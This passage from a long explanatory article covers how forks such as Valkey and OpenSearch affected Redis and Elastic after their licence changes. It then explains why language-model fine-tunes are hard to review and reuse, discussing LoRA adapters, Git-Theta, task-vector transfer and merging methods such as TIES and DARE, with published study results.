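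Valkey kept attracting contributors after its first six months. It had 29 regular contributors from 10 companies in that period and 52 from 13 companies over its first year. Only 22 of those 52 had previously contributed to Redis.

**Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.** Elasticsearch is a program for searching large collections of documents and system records. Its owner, Elastic, restricted the licence in February 2021 and complained that Amazon was profiting from the program without collaborating as open-source companies normally would. That April, Amazon released OpenSearch, a fork of the last open version.

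Elastic lost almost no programmers, because it already wrote nearly all the code itself. Its regular contributors added 96% of the new lines both in the year before the change and in the year after. OpenSearch also depended on one company for most of its early years. Regular contributors from Amazon added 80% of the new lines in its first year and 63% in its last year under Amazon's ownership. In that last year, one employee of the cloud company Aiven wrote most of what regular contributors from outside Amazon added. Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

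### Did the forks bring the open licences back?

Elastic added the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) as a licence option for Elasticsearch on 29 August 2024, and Redis did the same on 1 May 2025. The AGPL is an open-source licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version of the software as an online service to offer users its source code. Both projects are open source again, but on stricter terms than they had at first.

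Neither company said a fork had forced it to do this. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the 2021 change had worked: Amazon was fully invested in OpenSearch, and the confusion between the two companies' products had mostly cleared up. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said his company's change had also achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork. But he admitted that it had damaged the company's relationship with the Redis community.

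These statements are plausible, though they need some discounting because companies have good reason to present a retreat as a success. Both companies had objected to cloud providers selling their work, and once those providers had their own forks, a restrictive licence gave the companies less protection. If the statements are right, the fork helped bring about the return by ending the original dispute as well as by putting pressure on the company.

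The case that a fork put pressure on the steward is much stronger for Redis than for Elastic. Redis lost all its regular outside contributors, who had made more than half its commits, and it changed course about thirteen months after Valkey began. Elastic lost almost none and waited more than three years. Foster also used GitHub stars (public bookmarks) and fork counts as rough signs of usage. By these measures, the relicensed projects lost some users to their forks, with larger losses for Redis and Terraform than for Elasticsearch. But Terraform has kept its restrictive licence, so a popular, well-staffed fork is not enough to make a steward reverse its licence change.

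The companies may also have given up little by adding the AGPL. Foster cites an analysis by Rachel Stephens of RedMonk, who found no evidence that relicensing had improved companies' financial results. If the restrictive licences earned little, even mild pressure could have been enough to make the companies add the AGPL. Three cases can't separate these explanations. At most, they show that Valkey probably contributed to Redis's decision, while OpenSearch's influence on Elastic is much less certain.

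The forks continued after the companies returned to open-source licences. Amazon moved OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation less than three weeks after Elastic's announcement. Valkey's contributors now had a project that no single company controlled, and little reason to go back to a company that had already broken a promise about its licence.

### How most forks end

Famous cases give a poor idea of the typical fork. Zhou and colleagues summarise a study by Robles and González-Barahona of 220 forked projects mentioned on Wikipedia in 2011. Both the fork and the original survived in 43.6% of cases. Only the fork died in 29.8%, only the original died in 13.8%, and both failed in 8.7%. The two merged again in 3.2%. By this count more than half the forks succeeded, but a fork usually has to achieve something before it is mentioned on Wikipedia.

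Zhou and colleagues studied a much broader group, starting with the 47 million copies that GitHub listed as forks in June 2019. They searched for signs of independent development, such as a new name, a year of activity or pull requests from other people. They then removed course assignments, document collections and copies that had attracted almost no interest. This left 15,306 hard forks, or about one in every 3,000 copies. About 95% of the 300 they checked by hand seemed to be genuine.

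| Outcome | Hard forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fork outlived a project that was active when they split | 7,280 | 47.6% |
| Fork of an active project did not outlive it | 6,251 | 40.8% |
| Fork and a previously active project both stayed active | 723 | 4.7% |
| Fork of an inactive project kept going for more than six months | 632 | 4.1% |
| Fork of an inactive project stopped within six months | 420 | 2.7% |

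Both projects stayed active in only about 5% of pairs, compared with nearly 44% in the Wikipedia sample. The 5% includes 56 cases in which an inactive original became active again. The text of the 2020 study gives 8.8%, with a count that doesn't match, but its total appears to include 576 forks whose originals remained inactive.

Many GitHub projects belong to one person who eventually loses interest. If somebody else is still changing a copy a year later, the fork has outlived the original without restraining anyone, though it still helps users, who would otherwise have an abandoned program. The large share of forks that outlived the original therefore doesn't mean that users regularly replace bad stewards.

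Forks and originals seldom share work after they separate. Only 2,477 of the 15,306 pairs, about 16%, ever exchanged code in either direction, and 922 forks, or 6%, had any of their changes merged into the original. The method lowers these figures, because the researchers excluded forks that had sent back 30% or more of their commits, since these were probably social forks. They also missed some changes that maintainers had copied without leaving a clear trace in the history.

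Even so, the interviews suggest that forks and originals rarely exchange changes. Several fork owners hoped to merge with the original but had no concrete plans. Others said they were interested in the original's changes but hadn't taken any for a long time. As with private patches, merging takes more work as the two versions diverge. Users who rely on forking for accountability therefore often lose some of the benefit of shared improvements, since two groups have to fix the same faults separately.

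Licences can make the separation worse. Valkey's code is still under the BSD licence, so Redis can take improvements from it, but Valkey's developers can't copy Redis's newer code without accepting its stricter terms. OpenTofu's developers face a similar barrier until October 2027, when the first restricted version of Terraform, by then four years old, becomes open source.

### Conditions for a working fork

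A fork can give users an alternative without changing how the original steward behaves. OpenTofu has succeeded in giving people who reject IBM's terms an actively developed alternative, but it has done nothing for those who stay with Terraform and would prefer an open licence. To change the steward's behaviour, a fork has to take away something the steward values and can't easily replace. Redis was more exposed to this than HashiCorp because it depended on outsiders for much of its programming, while HashiCorp employed nearly everyone who worked regularly on Terraform.

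Users of single-company projects are in a difficult position because a company that writes all the code has the most freedom to act alone, and outsiders know that code least well. Outsiders can catch up, as OpenTofu's developers did, but those developers worked for companies that depended on Terraform and could afford to pay engineers to learn the code. A school or small charity that disliked the new licence had the same legal rights and access to the code, but would have needed someone else to do the work.

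When a few companies fund a fork, they may want to control it just as the old steward controlled the original. Foster found that Valkey and OpenTofu, which began under the Linux Foundation, had contributors from a wider range of employers than OpenSearch did under Amazon. She argues that forks like these are unlikely to be relicensed, because no single company has enough control to do it. But the dispute at The Document Foundation suggests that a foundation can protect a project from a takeover by one company and still treat contributors badly.

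A fork is easier to organise after a licence change than during gradual neglect, because the change gives everyone the same grievance on the same day and an obvious version to copy. Under neglect, users may drift away one at a time before enough of them agree to act. A steward can also keep the licence and restrict something else. Perforce moved the development and releases of Puppet, a tool for configuring computers, out of public view without relicensing the existing code. Users responded with a fork called OpenVox, which they could start because they already had the source.

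If nobody maintains a fork, the right to fork gives users little more than the right to keep an old copy. A team can run Terraform 1.5.7 indefinitely, but if someone finds a security flaw, the team will have to write a fix, find one that someone else has written, or stop using that version.

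## Why a fine-tune is hard to send back as a patch

A programmer who finds a security fix for one version of a program can usually read it and work out how to apply it to another. By contrast, a user who trains a language model to write better Welsh makes small changes to a very large number of weights. The model's developer can't tell by looking at these changes what they do, or whether they make the model worse at something else.

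### How many weights a fine-tune changes

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by 0.00001 or less. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that score well, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged.

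Even reinforcement learning makes a huge change by the standards of software. One round of it left 81.4% of the roughly 8 billion weights in Tülu 3 8B unchanged, but it still changed about 1.5 billion. Those changes were in nearly all of the model's tables of weights, so a reviewer couldn't narrow the search to one part of the model.

### Making the change smaller

Size is the easiest of these problems to solve. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the low-rank adapter. Suppose a layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights *W*. With an adapter, the layer computes

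*Wx* + *BAx*

where *B* is a tall, thin table and *A* is a short, wide one. Training sets the numbers in *B* and *A* and leaves *W* alone. *B* starts out full of zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until training begins.

Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a correction for every weight in *W*. In this small example, *B* and *A* hold three numbers each and their product holds nine:

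```
  B          A               BA
  1                       3  1  0
  0    ×   3  1  0   =    0  0  0
  2                       6  2  0
```

The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which here is 1. The saving grows with the size of the table. A rank-16 adapter for the 4,096 by 4,096 table described earlier holds only 0.78% as many numbers as the table. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used a lower rank and adapted only some of the tables. This cut the file for each fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone with the adapter can also subtract *BA* to recover the original weights, much as a programmer reverses a commit.

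The saving limits what the correction can be. In the example above, every row of the product must be a multiple of *A*. This limit often matters little in practice. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer* says that even very low ranks are enough for reinforcement learning.

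Those results are a little surprising, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights in ways that no low-rank product could reproduce exactly. Evidently quite different changes to the weights can produce similar scores. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two methods leave weight tables with very different structures.

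### Reviewing the change

A contributor could send a 35-megabyte adapter as easily as a short video, but the maintainer would then have to decide whether to accept it. Here is how a few changed weights might look in the format that Git uses for source code (the numbers are invented):

```
-   0.01312   -0.00457    0.02209
+   0.01309   -0.00461    0.02214
```

In the kernel example, a reviewer could see that the patch let a sensor report negative temperatures. Nobody could tell from these lines whether the contributor had improved the model's Welsh or taught it to recommend a particular bank. An adapter is shorter but no easier to read, and its individual numbers have no fixed meaning, since doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A* gives exactly the same model.

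The maintainer therefore has to judge the change by running the model. Software maintainers also run tests, but they can read the code too, and they know that a change to a temperature driver is unlikely to affect how the kernel stores files. Most language models aren't divided into separate parts like this, so training one on Welsh may change weights that it also uses for arithmetic.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, compared a medical fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3 8B with Meta's own general-purpose version. The medical model scored 94.3% on clinical knowledge, against 75.1% for Meta's. But it scored 52.3% against 66.2% on following instructions, and 50.0% against 62.2% on a programming test. It did worse on seven of eight general tests. (On a ninth, the medical model's score exactly repeats its score on another test, which looks like a copying error.)

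Both versions started from the same base model, and Meta's had much more general training afterwards, so some of this gap may not be damage. Either way, a maintainer would face an awkward choice, because replacing the general version with the medical one would help doctors but disappoint most other users.

Small losses are harder to notice. Suppose a maintainer tests a proposed change on 1,000 questions. The model gets 25 questions right that it used to get wrong, but misses 30 that it used to get right, so its score falls by half a percentage point. If the change had no real effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time, so the maintainer has no good grounds for rejecting it. But if the loss is real, accepting twenty changes like it could lower the score by ten points, and abilities that the test doesn't cover could decline without anyone noticing.

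### Raffel's proposal

In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (2021), the computer scientist Colin Raffel set out what a better system would need. He complained that developers release a model and then leave it frozen until a better one replaces it. If Python's developers had done that, he pointed out, the programming language would still lack Unicode, the standard for writing most of the world's scripts. A shorter version of the paper, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023.

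Raffel illustrated the idea with an imaginary language model called CLAMP. A university with little computing power trains version 1.0.0. Two other institutions independently train it further, and the maintainers merge their changes into version 1.0.1. Another group writes a test of how well the model handles non-native speakers' English. The maintainers later reject a proposed way to compress the model because the compressed version does badly on that test. Students add a module for other languages, which becomes version 1.1.0. A group that wants the model to handle source code forks it, because the maintainers consider that outside the project's scope. Years later the maintainers train a replacement from scratch and call it 2.0.0.

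The story depends on five things that software projects already have:

Contributors need to send a change without sending the whole model. Raffel's group showed that training as few as 0.5% of a model's weights could work about as well as training all of them. Adapters have since largely met this need.

Maintainers need to combine changes that people made separately. Raffel suggested averaging them, giving more influence to the weights that matter most to each contributor's task. Researchers have made a lot of progress on merging fine-tunes of the same base model.

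Raffel wanted maintainers to test each proposed change on a set of tasks and check it for bias. In 2021 people usually judged a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on dozens of tasks, which would have taken a great deal of computation to repeat for every contribution. Raffel hoped that models able to do many tasks without fine-tuning would reduce that computation. Today's chat models can do this, so a maintainer can test them by asking questions directly, but must still decide which tests are enough. The 2023 article quotes the software researcher Christian Kästner, who says the challenge is to evaluate whether a model is "acceptable" rather than "correct".

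Under Raffel's scheme, a change from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 would mean that performance on the supported tasks hadn't fallen significantly. Anyone can number releases this way, but how far users can trust the numbers depends on how well the tests measure that performance.

Models should be modular, so that users can add a module for a language or a skill the way programmers add a software library. People already use adapters in roughly this way, but an adapter made for one version of a model may fail on the next.

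In a later talk, *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, Kandpal and Raffel added that contributors without much hardware need some way to train and run large models. A laptop is enough to compile and test a patch to Linux, but not to fine-tune the largest open-weight models.

### Version control for weights

Raffel's group also built one of the missing tools, Git-Theta, which extends Git to track model weights as well as source code (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023). Git's usual add-on for large files treats a model as one block of data, so changing one weight requires storing another full copy. Git-Theta stores only the tables of weights that have changed. For an adapter, it stores only the adapter's thin tables.

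The researchers tested Git-Theta on T0 3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. Git-Theta stored an adapter's changes in 0.27 gigabytes, while the usual add-on stored a full copy in 11.4 gigabytes. Full fine-tunes still took more than 10 gigabytes each. Git-Theta was slower, taking almost eight minutes to prepare the adapter update for storage, compared with less than two and a half minutes for the usual add-on.

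If two contributors change the same table, Git-Theta lets the maintainer keep either contributor's version, return to the version before both changes, or average the two. None of these options requires information about what the contributors were trying to achieve, so the maintainer still has to check whether the result works. Git-Theta's diff lists the tables that differ, which could be nearly all of them after a full fine-tune.

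Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny numerical difference might affect a model's answers. They thought testing for this was intractable, because in the worst case it would mean running the model on every input it might ever receive. In their own trial, after they trained T0 on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell slightly on another dataset for much the same task.

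*MGit*, by Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, presents a similar tool for managing families of models. MGit records which model each derivative came from and can cut storage to as little as a seventh. In a study with 20 machine-learning practitioners, it made a model-updating task three times as fast on average. Such tools make changes easier to store and trace, but a maintainer still has to decide which changes to accept.

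### Reapplying a fine-tune to a new base model

The owner of a private kernel patch can reapply it whenever a new version comes out. The owner of a fine-tune can try something similar by adding its task vector to the new base model:

new fine-tune = new base + (old fine-tune − old base)

If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.48 in the new base model, adding the 0.03 change gives 0.51. This addition requires no training and no access to the original examples.

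Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this in a case very close to the Welsh example. They fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala, with about 15,000 examples each. They then added each task vector to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions in the same language, where guessing would score about 25%.

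| Correct answers | Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.0, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 plus task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 30.8% | 43.2% | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Malagasy | 23.1% | 30.8% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| Sinhala | 23.3% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

The Turkish fine-tune kept its full advantage, and the Malagasy one did slightly better than before. The Sinhala one was no longer useful, because Llama 3.1 alone already did better than the old fine-tuned model.

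The same method can transfer much more than a language. Cao and colleagues took everything that Meta's later training had added to Llama 3 70B and transferred it to the base version of Llama 3.1. The resulting model reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own finished Llama 3.1. The medical fine-tune also still worked after the transfer, though its clinical knowledge score fell from 94.3% to 89.4%.

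### When the transfer fails

Lin and colleagues also tested how far apart two versions of a model can be for a task vector from one to work on the other. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published copies of the model from different points in its pretraining. The pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage with more science and mathematics. The researchers treated five copies as separate versions and fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then added the task vectors from the four earlier versions to the last one and tested it on school mathematics problems.

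| Last version of OLMo 2 7B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 65.5% |
| Plus task vector from the middle of stage two | 77.1% |
| Plus task vector from the end of stage one | 70.3% |
| Plus task vector from the middle of stage one | 17.3% |
| Plus task vector from early in stage one | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned directly | 75.5% |

The nearest task vector worked slightly better than fine-tuning the last version directly, while the two most distant ones ruined the model. More fine-tuning repaired the damage and brought all of these models to between 77% and 79%, but it requires the training data and computing power that the method was meant to save.

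Transfer can also fail between two official releases. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics adapter for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B model and moved it unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on the same kind of school problems fell from 81.0% to 40.0%, whereas an adapter trained for the new version scored 84.9%. A programming adapter's score on one test rose from 62.8% to 75.6% after the same move, so adapter owners can't assume that success on one skill predicts success on another.

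Gu and colleagues found a remedy. The update had mostly changed the parts of the model thought to store knowledge, so they randomly switched some of those parts off during training to make the adapter depend on them less. A mathematics adapter trained this way scored 84.6% on the new version. But the adapter's owner has to do this when first training it, before the new version exists. The method also works only if the developer made the new version by training the old one further. Gu and colleagues consider direct transfer infeasible between models that began from different random weights, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

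Models that began separately may learn similar things but store them in different places. A weight that helps one model recognise road signs may do something unrelated in another, so adding a correction at the same position achieves very little. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, measured this with two image-recognition models of identical design trained on different sets of pictures. Fine-tuning the target model directly raised its average score on eight tasks by 32.0 percentage points. Adding the other model's task vectors, which are the changes fine-tuning made to its weights, raised the score by 0.3 points.

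They then tried to translate the task vectors. Their method runs the same pictures through both models, records each layer's outputs, and finds the rotation that best aligns one model's outputs with the other's. It applies that rotation to the task vector before adding it. With 20 example pictures per category, this gained 15.2 points, just under half the gain from fine-tuning. The user therefore still needs some examples from the task, and gets a weaker model than fine-tuning would produce.

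Research on this is moving quickly. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a handful of labelled examples to work out which way each weight in the new model should move, and discards the parts of the task vector that point the other way. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than earlier methods, including for transfers between models of different sizes.

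Git often warns a programmer when a patch no longer fits, and the compiler catches many of the conflicts that Git misses. A computer will add a task vector to any model with tables of the same size without such a warning, so the owner has to test the result to find out if it is useless. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which proposes another transfer method, recommends that people keep monitoring and validating models they update this way.

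### Why developers train a successor instead

Developers seldom change the weights of a model they have already released, and they have sensible reasons not to. Raffel's remark that released models are never updated is slightly too strong, though, because some developers continue training an old model and publish the result under a new number, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5.

Changing a model's weights could break work that other people have built on them. If Alibaba had replaced Qwen2 without notice, the Qwen2 mathematics adapter might have stopped working properly for the people who relied on it. Alibaba published Qwen2.5 separately, so users could keep the version their adapters fit and move when they were ready.

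Any change to the base model also creates a lot of work for the developer. Cao and colleagues at Meta describe how developers have to repeat the later stages of training, and the evaluation, after each update to a base model. Doing this for a single improvement, such as better Welsh, makes less sense than collecting many improvements and doing the work once, for a successor that can also have newer training data and a better design.

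Owners of fine-tunes often have less reason to send changes back than the kernel's contributors do. The imaginary router company in the kernel example had good reason to spend fifteen days getting its patch accepted, because it would otherwise have spent ten days of an engineer's time every year. Someone who has kept the training data for a small fine-tune can rerun the training on a new base model, though checking the result takes extra time. Gu and colleagues needed 14 to 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each adapter for a set of common-sense reasoning tasks. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, retraining one would cost less than $50. For a company with a thousand customers' adapters, retraining would take about 20,000 processor hours, and the company would have to store all those customers' data in the meantime.

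Even if a developer accepted the Welsh fine-tune, the improvement might not last. A driver fix stays in later versions of the kernel unless somebody removes it. A developer who trains the next model from new random weights starts without the old model's changes, and adding the old task vector to the new model would probably do little good. The Welsh text itself would be more useful to the developer, because it could go into the training data for every later model.

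## How model merging combines separate fine-tunes

Suppose one person has fine-tuned a model on Welsh, and another has fine-tuned the same model on medical questions. Someone who wants both skills in one model can download the two fine-tunes and combine their weights by arithmetic, without training data or help from either person. The arithmetic is quick. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*, combined five fine-tunes of a model with 4 billion weights in about 37 seconds. It is harder to predict how well the merged model will perform.

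### Why an average of two models can work

Averaging the weights of two working networks can easily produce one that doesn't work. For example, a network with two units can compute the absolute value of a number, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, and the network adds the two outputs. The network works with weights of 1 and −1, and also with −1 and 1, because it doesn't matter which unit handles the negative numbers. But averaging these two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every input.

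Large models that start from different random weights have the same problem, which is also why task vectors transfer poorly between them. Fine-tunes of the same base model mostly avoid it because the base model's units already have established functions, and fine-tuning usually adjusts them only a little.

Researchers often picture a model's possible weights as a landscape, where each point is one setting of the weights and its height is the model's error. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to end up in the same valley, so the point halfway between two of them, which is their average, is usually low as well. Separately trained models tend to lie in different valleys with a ridge between them. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which networks that had shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, while averaging networks with entirely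 separate training could be catastrophic.

Fine-tunes of the same base model don't always average well, because training can move one of them out of the low-error region the others share. *Model soups* (2022), which made averaging popular, warns that this can happen when training changes the weights in large steps. It recommends adding fine-tunes to the average one at a time and keeping each one only if the average then does better on a separate test. This worked better than averaging all the fine-tunes.

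The valley explains why a merged model still works, but not why it might have both parents' skills. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, the signals inside a base model with two task vectors added were roughly the sum of the signals in two models with one task vector each. This approximation is sometimes poor, and the merged model then performs poorly too.

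### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

Plain averaging of *n* models is

merged = (model 1 + model 2 + … + model *n*) / *n*

Each fine-tune is the base model plus a task vector, so the same formula can be written as

merged = base + (sum of the task vectors) / *n*

*THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and the Thai language, uses a weighted version of this formula. The main drawback of averaging is that it shrinks changes made by only one fine-tune. If the Welsh fine-tune raised a weight by 0.08 and seven other fine-tunes did not change it, the average of all eight raises it by only 0.01.

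Task arithmetic, from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), lets the user choose how strongly to apply the changes:

merged = base + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

Setting λ to 1/*n* gives the plain average, and setting it to 1 adds every change in full. A user can also subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues designed TIES to stop fine-tunes from cancelling each other out. The name stands for its three steps: trim, elect sign and merge.

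1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. If the total is positive, the merged model will raise that weight; if it is negative, the merged model will lower it.
3. Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

The first step does little harm. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as models that kept all of them.

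Here are two invented task vectors for a model with four weights. TIES keeps the three largest changes in each, so it drops A's −0.1 and B's −0.2. Both task arithmetic and TIES use λ = 1.

| Change to | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tune B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
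| TIES | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TIES keeps A's large change to the first weight and B's to the second, while averaging more than halves both. A raised the fourth weight by 0.7 and B lowered it by 0.4. Because the sum is positive, TIES discards B's change. If B is the Welsh fine-tune, some of its ability in Welsh may have depended on that change. TIES keeps A's change only because it is larger, and no reviewer has judged it to be better. Averaging would instead raise the weight by 0.15, a change neither contributor tried.

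Conflicts like this are common. Yadav, Tam and colleagues found them even when they merged only two models, and more often as they merged more models.

DARE, another popular method, sets a random share of each task vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops half the changes, it doubles the others, so A might become (1.6, 0, 0.6, 0) on one run and (0, −0.2, 0, 1.4) on the next. The user then combines the thinned-out task vectors by task arithmetic or TIES, hoping they will collide in fewer places.

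Evolutionary merging automates the choice of recipe. A program generates many recipes, which might specify how much of each model to use in each layer. It scores the resulting models on a test, keeps the best recipes and varies them to produce the next batch.

### Putting several specialists into one model

One use of merging is to replace several specialised models with a single model that has all their skills. Cai and colleagues tested this with unusually close control. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model separately for mathematics, programming, science, following instructions, and using external tools such as a search function. They then merged all five and compared the result with each specialist on its own subject. These are some of the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

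| Test | Specialist | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.6 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| Programming | 47.3 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 57.5 |
| Science | 52.9 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 55.6 |
| Following instructions | 84.6 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| Using tools | 67.5 | 34.1 | 31.5 | 34.8 | 31.8 |

Three of the merges beat the programming specialist by about ten points, perhaps because the mathematics and science specialists had also learned to reason at length. But the merges did far worse than the tool-use specialist on tool use. The four specialists with no training in tool use scored between 28% and 30% on that test, so merging removed most of what the tool-use specialist had learned. This loss is easy to miss in the average across all the tests, where task arithmetic kept 96% of the specialists' performance.

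The good results also depended on the base model. When Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, all six methods they tried scored below the specialists on all eight tests. The best method kept only 57% of the specialists' performance on average.

They did find a way to preserve tool use, but it required training a new model, which answered practice questions while the relevant specialist corrected it word by word. On Qwen3-8B, this model scored 66.9% on tool use, almost level with the specialist. The training took nearly 13 hours of computing. It also used questions for each subject and started from a model that had already trained on most of the specialists' data, so someone with only the five sets of weights couldn't have done it.

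The largest study of how size affects merging, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), used Google's PaLM 2, whose weights are not public. It covered 384 merges of two to eight specialists, using models with between 1 billion and 64 billion weights. Larger models generally merged better, as did models already trained to follow instructions. With ordinary 8-billion-weight models, the merged model's performance fell from 66% of the specialists' level when two were merged to 39% when eight were. With instruction-trained models of the same size, it fell only from 91% to 86%. At 64 billion weights, the choice between averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE made little difference.

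The merged models usually trailed the specialists on the specialists' own tasks, but they did better on tasks that none of the specialists had trained for. On those tasks, merges of more than six large, instruction-trained models beat a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks together. This result is the best evidence that merging lets people build a model together without coordinating.

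*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that larger models are easier to merge, and that most of the benefit comes from the first few specialists. In its headline result, merged models built from nine specialists had an average error 42% lower at 32 billion weights than at half a billion. This is less persuasive than it looks, because a larger model would make fewer errors even without merging.

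Some combinations fail whatever the method. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on eight language tasks, then merged each set of eight specialists with five methods. The merged models lost at least 13% of the specialists' performance on average for every base model and method. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain averaging lowered the sentiment score only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but the score for judging whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 88.0% to 63.2%. All five methods gave exactly 63.2% on that task, about what a model would get by answering "no" every time.

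In one experiment that merged random groups of eight public adapters, all made for the same base model, only one group in 25 stayed within 10% of the original adapters' performance.

In their statistical tests, the choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of method. Disagreements between the weight changes, including the opposing signs that TIES is meant to resolve, were poor predictors of which merges would fail. Differences in how the models represented their inputs internally predicted failure much better. Cai and colleagues also found that sign conflicts poorly predicted which merges would lose tool use. So people can't tell whether two fine-tunes are compatible by comparing their weight files. They have to run the models or try the merge.

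### Improving the base model with other people's fine-tunes

Collective improvement would need a more ambitious kind of merging, in which many people's unrelated fine-tunes combine into a better general model. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They downloaded twelve public fine-tunes for each of four open-weight models. The Llama 3.2 3B set included fine-tunes for mathematics, safety, smart homes and judging offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. The researchers merged random selections using six methods and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks.

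Task arithmetic worked best overall. They set it up to divide by the number of models, so in effect it was plain averaging. These are the results with all twelve fine-tunes:

| Base model | Base model's average score | Merged model's gain, in points | Fine-tunes that beat the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3% | 0.89 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 0.88 | 3 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 1.56 | 3 of 12 |
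| Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 0.74 | 4 of 12 |

Most of the fine-tunes were worse than their base model on these general tests, but averaging all twelve produced a model that was better than the base every time. TIES barely changed the scores. Two newer methods that move the weights much further from the base model made all four models worse, in one case by almost nine points.

Hitit and colleagues also report that the merge beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models, but their figures don't establish this. For every base model, the same table shows at least two individual fine-tunes scoring higher than the one counted as the best. Since some fine-tunes did beat each base model, the merge's lead over the true best fine-tune, if any, must be smaller than the gains over the base models listed here.

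The gains are probably small because averaging cancels most of what the fine-tunes learned. The researchers found that the twelve task vectors pointed in largely unrelated directions. If twelve such changes are equally large, their average is only about 29% as large as any one of them. This keeps the merged model close to the base model and apparently removes more harm than good. But a Welsh fine-tune would contribute only a twelfth of its original change, so the merged model would probably be little better at Welsh than the base model.

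Choosing models more deliberately can give better results. In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematical fine-tunes of Qwen3 8B. The six-way merge did about as well in each subject as a merge of that subject's three models alone, but someone still had to choose six suitable models from the thousands available.

### The leaderboard merges

Hobbyists were merging models long before researchers tested merges this carefully. In late 2023 and early 2024, merged models held many of the top places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a low-compute alternative to retraining a model or running several side by side, and the low compute requirement helps explain why merging became so popular. Anyone could use a free program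 called MergeKit to combine two highly ranked models and submit the result. Other people then merged the new leader with another model, and it soon became hard to trace which models a merge came from.

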